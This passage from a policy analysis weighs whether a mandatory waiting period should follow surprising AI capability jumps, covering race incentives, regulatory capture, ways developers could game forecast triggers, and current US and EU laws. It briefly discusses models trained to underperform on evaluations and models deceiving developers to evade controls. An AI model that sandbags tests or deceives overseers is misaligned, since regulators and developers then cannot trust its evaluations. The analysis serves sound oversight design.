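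These losses are enormous, but a catastrophe could be far worse. If it killed all 8 billion people, the waits would on average save as many lives as they lost if they reduced its probability by 1 in 770 in the first case and 1 in 39,000 in the second. Bostrom instead asks what would give people alive today the longest expected lives. He finds that even a very high risk of extinction can be worth taking for a chance of much longer life, because these people will otherwise die within decades. He still favours some delay in many scenarios, typically of months or a few years.

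Whether waits could reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 770 depends on how large the risk is and how quickly safety research reduces it. Gan's scenario, fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, implies that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. If so, 126 days would remove about 30%. Starting from a 10% risk, that is a reduction of about 3 percentage points, more than 20 times the break-even amount. Starting from a 0.1% risk, the reduction is only about 1 in 3,300. The waits would then cause more deaths than they prevented if AI could prevent half of all deaths, but would still be worthwhile if it could prevent only 1%.

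## Whether the wait should be compulsory

Premise 6 is that a binding rule works better than case-by-case judgement. A developer that thinks a wait is worthwhile can already choose to wait, as Anthropic plans to do for 14 days. The case for a law therefore requires a reason to expect that developers left alone would wait too little, and that legislators would do better.

### Waiting alone

The usual reason for making the wait compulsory is competition. Suppose two developers each have a surprisingly capable model ready and can release it now or wait 60 days. A developer that waits alone loses $20 million a day, of which $12 million goes to its rival. If both wait, customers have nothing newer to switch to, and each developer loses only $8 million a day. Waiting also saves a developer $600 million in expected lawsuits and lost trust. The table uses these invented numbers to show what one developer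 gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing immediately.

| | Rival releases | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | 0 | +720 |
| Developer waits | −600 | +120 |

Each developer earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release, although each would be $120 million better off if both waited. A law could make both wait. Counting harm to everyone else, which the table leaves out, would strengthen the case for a law.

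A rule triggered by surprise fits this picture less well, because it would usually stop one developer at a time. The surprised company loses $600 million and its rival gains $720 million. If surprises are equally common at both companies, each gains a net $120 million for every pair of waits. But if one company has to wait twice and its rival once, the first loses $480 million overall and the rival gains $840 million. The first company would then have good reason to oppose the rule or evade it.

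Developers have behaved better than the table predicts. OpenAI gave up releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next training run. Amodei credits a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and says those companies almost always take more interest after a few recruits do. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

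Anthropic wants a law that makes everyone wait 60 to 90 days, but has committed itself to only 14. This gap suggests a limit to what example alone can achieve. Some of it may reflect caution about a new procedure, since Anthropic calls its wait an experiment, but competition probably explains much of the rest.

### Promises and launch days

A company that promises to wait can later withdraw the promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is what we would expect if the race argument is right, although a company may also revise a promise because it was badly designed.

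Broken or diluted promises also make later ones less useful. Westover points out that others find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous, whereas slowing down now requires a sacrifice and so shows that the company means it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups urged the Senate to set binding standards. They welcomed the developers' voluntary commitments to transparency but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

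If a rule fixed in advance requires a wait, anyone who wants to launch sooner must ask for an exemption. Without such a rule, an employee who wants a delay must persuade colleagues who have already announced a launch. Some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to its favourable metrics. A compulsory wait for every update would have given those testers time to investigate. A wait triggered only by surprising capability jumps would not have helped them.

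### What compulsion gets wrong

No fixed waiting period suits every fault. In the earlier worked examples, the best wait was 18 days, about 160 days or none at all, depending on how fast testers found faults and how much harm the faults could do, so a 60-day wait fits none of them. A developer that knows its own model could in principle choose a better wait, if it had the right incentives.

Regulators may not have the skill or staff to choose better either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal gate for new models. The gate's strength would depend on whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six models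 a year and the agency reviewed each model for 60 days, it would have about five under review at any time. A selective trigger has the advantage of reducing this load. If it picked two of every six models, fewer than two would be under review at a time. A fixed wait would still apply if the agency were overwhelmed, although nobody might be using the time.

Large companies may bear delay more easily than small ones. A start-up with a year's cash would use up a sixth of it during a 60-day wait, while an established developer could keep selling its older models. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracted this accusation.

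Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's interests influence what it asks for. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a draft bill that the company circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. He found it much weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it already was. However, the company seems to have wanted light rules for itself, which is a different kind of self-interest from wanting heavy rules for its rivals.

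Amodei's waiting period would also be an odd way to protect the leading companies. It applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so they would wait first and their competitors would gain time to catch up. The capture argument is stronger against expensive paperwork that every developer must complete. Lawmakers could reduce that burden with a revenue threshold, but this could exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. Wang suggests a minimum level of capability instead, which would exempt harmless models whoever makes them.

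Foreign developers are harder to regulate, because an American law could restrict what they sell in the United States but not how they use their models at home. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is several months behind the American frontier but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models and algorithms. On that estimate, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for repeated 60-day waits would use up about a third of the year. Slower American progress would also leave China less to copy, and better security during the wait could lengthen the American lead. Foreign competition therefore limits how long a national wait can be, but it does not rule out one of 60 days.

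### How developers would avoid being surprised

These objections apply to any compulsory wait. A wait triggered by surprise has another problem. The developer writes the forecast, so if exceeding it brings a penalty, the developer can avoid the penalty by forecasting differently.

The easiest way for a developer to avoid the alarm is to forecast high. In the earlier example, an honest forecast of 150 with a standard deviation of 3 puts the alarm at 159, and a real jump of 9 points has a 50% chance of setting it off. If the developer instead forecasts 154 with a standard deviation of 4, the alarm moves to 166, and the chance of catching the same jump falls to about 1%.

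An auditor could eventually notice the high central estimate, because after six ordinary models the results would average 4 points below forecast, more than three standard errors if the misses were independent. An inflated standard deviation is harder to prove. If a developer kept its central estimate at 150 but claimed a standard deviation of 5, the alarm would move to 165. Six results with a true standard deviation of 3 would look suspiciously close together, but an honest forecaster whose true standard deviation was 5 would get results that close about one time in eight.

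Developers could also test less thoroughly by leaving out the tests most likely to produce a high score, using a weak scaffold, or no longer trying to improve elicitation once the score neared the limit. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might even train models to underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on such tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Deliberate undertesting would be harder to detect, because an auditor cannot easily tell whether somebody decided not to run a test or nobody thought of it.

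This incentive would do harm even if no jump ever occurred. Developers now run difficult tests partly because they want to know the answer, and a rule that attaches a 60-day delay to a bad result would give them a reason not to find out. This would resemble the magnet effect in stock markets, in which the prospect of a trading halt changes how traders behave before any halt occurs.

The last method is to split a jump into steps. Suppose a developer releases the 9-point jump as three models, each 3 points above a newly updated forecast. Each has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the three-standard-deviation limit, and the chance that at least one does is about 7%. Splitting is less objectionable if months separate the steps, because users and testers can then learn from each one. If all three models come out within three weeks, the developer has avoided the wait without giving users and testers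 time to learn.

### Taking the forecast out of the developer's hands

Filing the forecast with an outside body before training begins would prevent the developer from rewriting it after seeing an early checkpoint, but not from filing a deliberately inflated forecast in the first place. Better forecasting before training would be useful even without a wait, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for it as part of oversight that begins long before release.

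It would help if the outside body set the spread itself, using the whole industry's forecasting record, and let the developer supply only the central estimate. The body could also discourage high forecasts by requiring developers to prepare for them. A developer that says its next model may score 166 should have the security and monitoring suited to such a model before it starts training. A developer that inflated its forecast would then have to prepare for the jump, which is much of what the rule was meant to achieve.

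Outsiders could make the forecast instead. They know less than the developer and would be surprised more often, sometimes by results the developer had good reason to expect. That could be useful, because a developer that wanted to avoid a wait would have to explain beforehand why its model should do well. The developer might exaggerate, so the outsiders would need evidence, such as records of the computing power it used. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log and disclose their use of computing power and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to police a slowdown, when companies would have much more reason to cheat, but think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then.

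The rule can deal with splitting by measuring how far a model's capabilities are from a baseline, instead of how surprising they are. Wang's baseline is the last model that completed a wait, so small steps add up until one of them triggers the rule. She would also penalise a developer that wrongly claimed its model was not covered.

The penalty would have to be very large. At $20 million a day, avoiding a 60-day wait is worth $1.2 billion. If auditors catch one evasion in four, a fine deters only if it exceeds $4.8 billion. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 60-day violation would therefore bring a fine of at most $60 million, a twentieth of what the developer saved. A longer wait might deter better than a fine, but at the same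 detection rate it would have to exceed 240 days.

If every frontier model had to wait, no forecast would be needed, and developers could test as hard as they liked without risking a longer delay. The drawback is that models with no surprises would wait too, and people would argue instead about what counts as a new model or as research. A compromise would make every frontier model wait briefly while outsiders run a fixed set of tests, and wait longer if the results exceed the outsiders' forecast. With waits of 14 and 60 days, developers could still save 46 days by gaming the tests, but they would no longer control the tests or the forecast.

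### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main laws and bills contains a fixed waiting period after a surprising result, or after any other result.

| Measure | Status | What it provides before or at release | A minimum wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | In force, voluntary | Federal agencies may get up to 30 days' early access | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers publish safety protocols | No |
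| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks | No |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | No, but it sets an expected testing time |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers publish a report, and the government can block a dangerous model | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers need approval | No, the delay lasts until approval |
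| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test the model | No, but a regulator could limit the pace of progress |

President Trump's executive order comes closest in the number of days. A developer that gives agencies the full 30 days and holds its release until they finish has in effect accepted a wait, but developers can also offer less time or refuse. Amodei wanted the order to require testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

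State laws concentrate on disclosure. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). The RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Under both laws, a model that deceives its developer to evade controls can count as such an incident (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). These reporting deadlines apply after something has gone wrong, whereas a waiting period would delay deployment beforehand. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

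The 20 business days in the European code, which miclchen quotes, give testers some time, but a developer can do much of the testing while preparing to launch, so the code need not delay the launch.

The three federal proposals would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt its own waiting period.

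- **FRONTIER** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original version on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version required a public report on each new model "before or when" its developer deployed it, so both could happen on the same day. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing and incident reports, a provision that disappeared by December.
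- **MONITOR** would create a licensing system, in which independent organisations check models and a developer may not release an advanced model without approval.
- **SAFE AI** would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. It is the only one that deals directly with the speed of progress. CAISI could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development.

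A waiting period might count as such a bound, which would make the SAFE AI Act the most likely legal basis for one. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but only if someone recognised the emergency.

The government already delays some releases without any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. The administration asked OpenAI to restrict early access to GPT-5.6 and, as *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions, used export controls to delay Claude Fable. A written rule would therefore partly replace officials' informal judgement as well as developers'. Companies would at least know in advance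 what they had to do and for how long.

### Critics who want more than a wait

Many of Amodei's critics think his plan requires too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström thought the proposal amounted to slowing to 50 km/h, but after the second he thought 85 was closer. He also rejects Amodei's condition that longer waits must bind everyone, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

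The race table shows why companies resist this conclusion, but it does not refute it, because it includes only profits. Amodei has a better reply, which is that if one company stopped alone, it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Whether he is right depends on how quickly others would catch up and how much more careful Anthropic would be than they would. Häggström's argument is about what a company owes the world when no law requires it to wait, so it is not a reason to prefer voluntary waits to compulsory ones.

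Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to go beyond a longer wait and pause AI research as soon as possible, using the pause to seek an agreement with China. He disputes Amodei's apparent belief that American measures alone can make the risks very small, because he thinks the necessary slowdown would far outlast the American lead.

His colleagues also propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year, which they think is probably still not enough. That is nearly three times the delay Gould and Bostock found for 60-day waits, though the two estimates use different milestones. Unlike a surprise trigger, a cap doesn't depend on test scores, so developers gain nothing by testing badly. But auditors must distinguish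 capabilities research from other work, and a cap doesn't stop a company from releasing a surprising model the day it finishes training.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use, because otherwise the company can keep building on a model that outsiders cannot examine. Dwarkesh Patel's proposal would start the waiting period only at public release, which would give companies a reason not to keep models secret. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes his concern that releasing ever stronger models may become so unpopular that developers fear a strong government reaction. After a jump in hacking ability, though, his rule would reward companies for releasing the model as fast as possible, when defenders need time to prepare for it.

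Mowshowitz also agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In theory, liability could replace a compulsory wait, because a developer that had to pay for all the damage its model did would wait whenever waiting was worthwhile. Both men think liability is not enough by itself. The clearest reason is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so it will take too little care to prevent one. Amodei adds that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Otherwise, a developer might treat the end of a 60-day wait as proof that it had been careful.

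### A date or a condition

If a restriction ends when the developer meets a safety standard, it can last as long as it takes to find and fix the problem, whether that is a week or a year. A restriction that ends on a fixed date can't adjust in this way, so it may end before the problem is fixed or continue after it has been.

The difficulty is deciding when the developer has met the standard. OpenAI's safety policy required it to halt some work until it had specified protections that would meet its standard for Critical models. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* calls this condition circular, because OpenAI had never published the standard. The company could follow its procedure perfectly without outsiders learning anything about whether the model was safe. An outside judge would help only if it had public criteria and the knowledge to apply them.

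Westover thinks we do not yet have that knowledge for the most capable models. Safety arguments will be complicated and disputed, and auditors under pressure to continue may approve dangerous models or favour some companies. A condition can also discourage testing, as a surprise trigger can, because a developer has less to explain if it avoids tasks on which its model might misbehave. The AI Futures Project argues that a government can use a vague standard to punish a company it dislikes, while a rule with the same numbers for everyone leaves less room for that. Bribery would still be possible, but easier to recognise.

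Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable if the government can block models, but he prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His position seems right when testers have already found a serious fault, because reaching day 60 does not make the model safe to release. It is less convincing when nobody has found anything and the regulator is only uneasy.

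American drug regulation combines a fixed initial waiting period with holds that last until the company has answered specific objections. An AI law could do the same, but it would also have to specify what happens if the agency does nothing by the deadline. If the model is released by default, an overworked agency will let some dangerous models through, but if the ban continues by default, the agency can block a product indefinitely without giving a reason. The law could set a different default depending on the jump. For example, if a model far exceeded its forecast in hacking, its hacking abilities would stay restricted until the agency approved them, while the rest of the model would become available on schedule.
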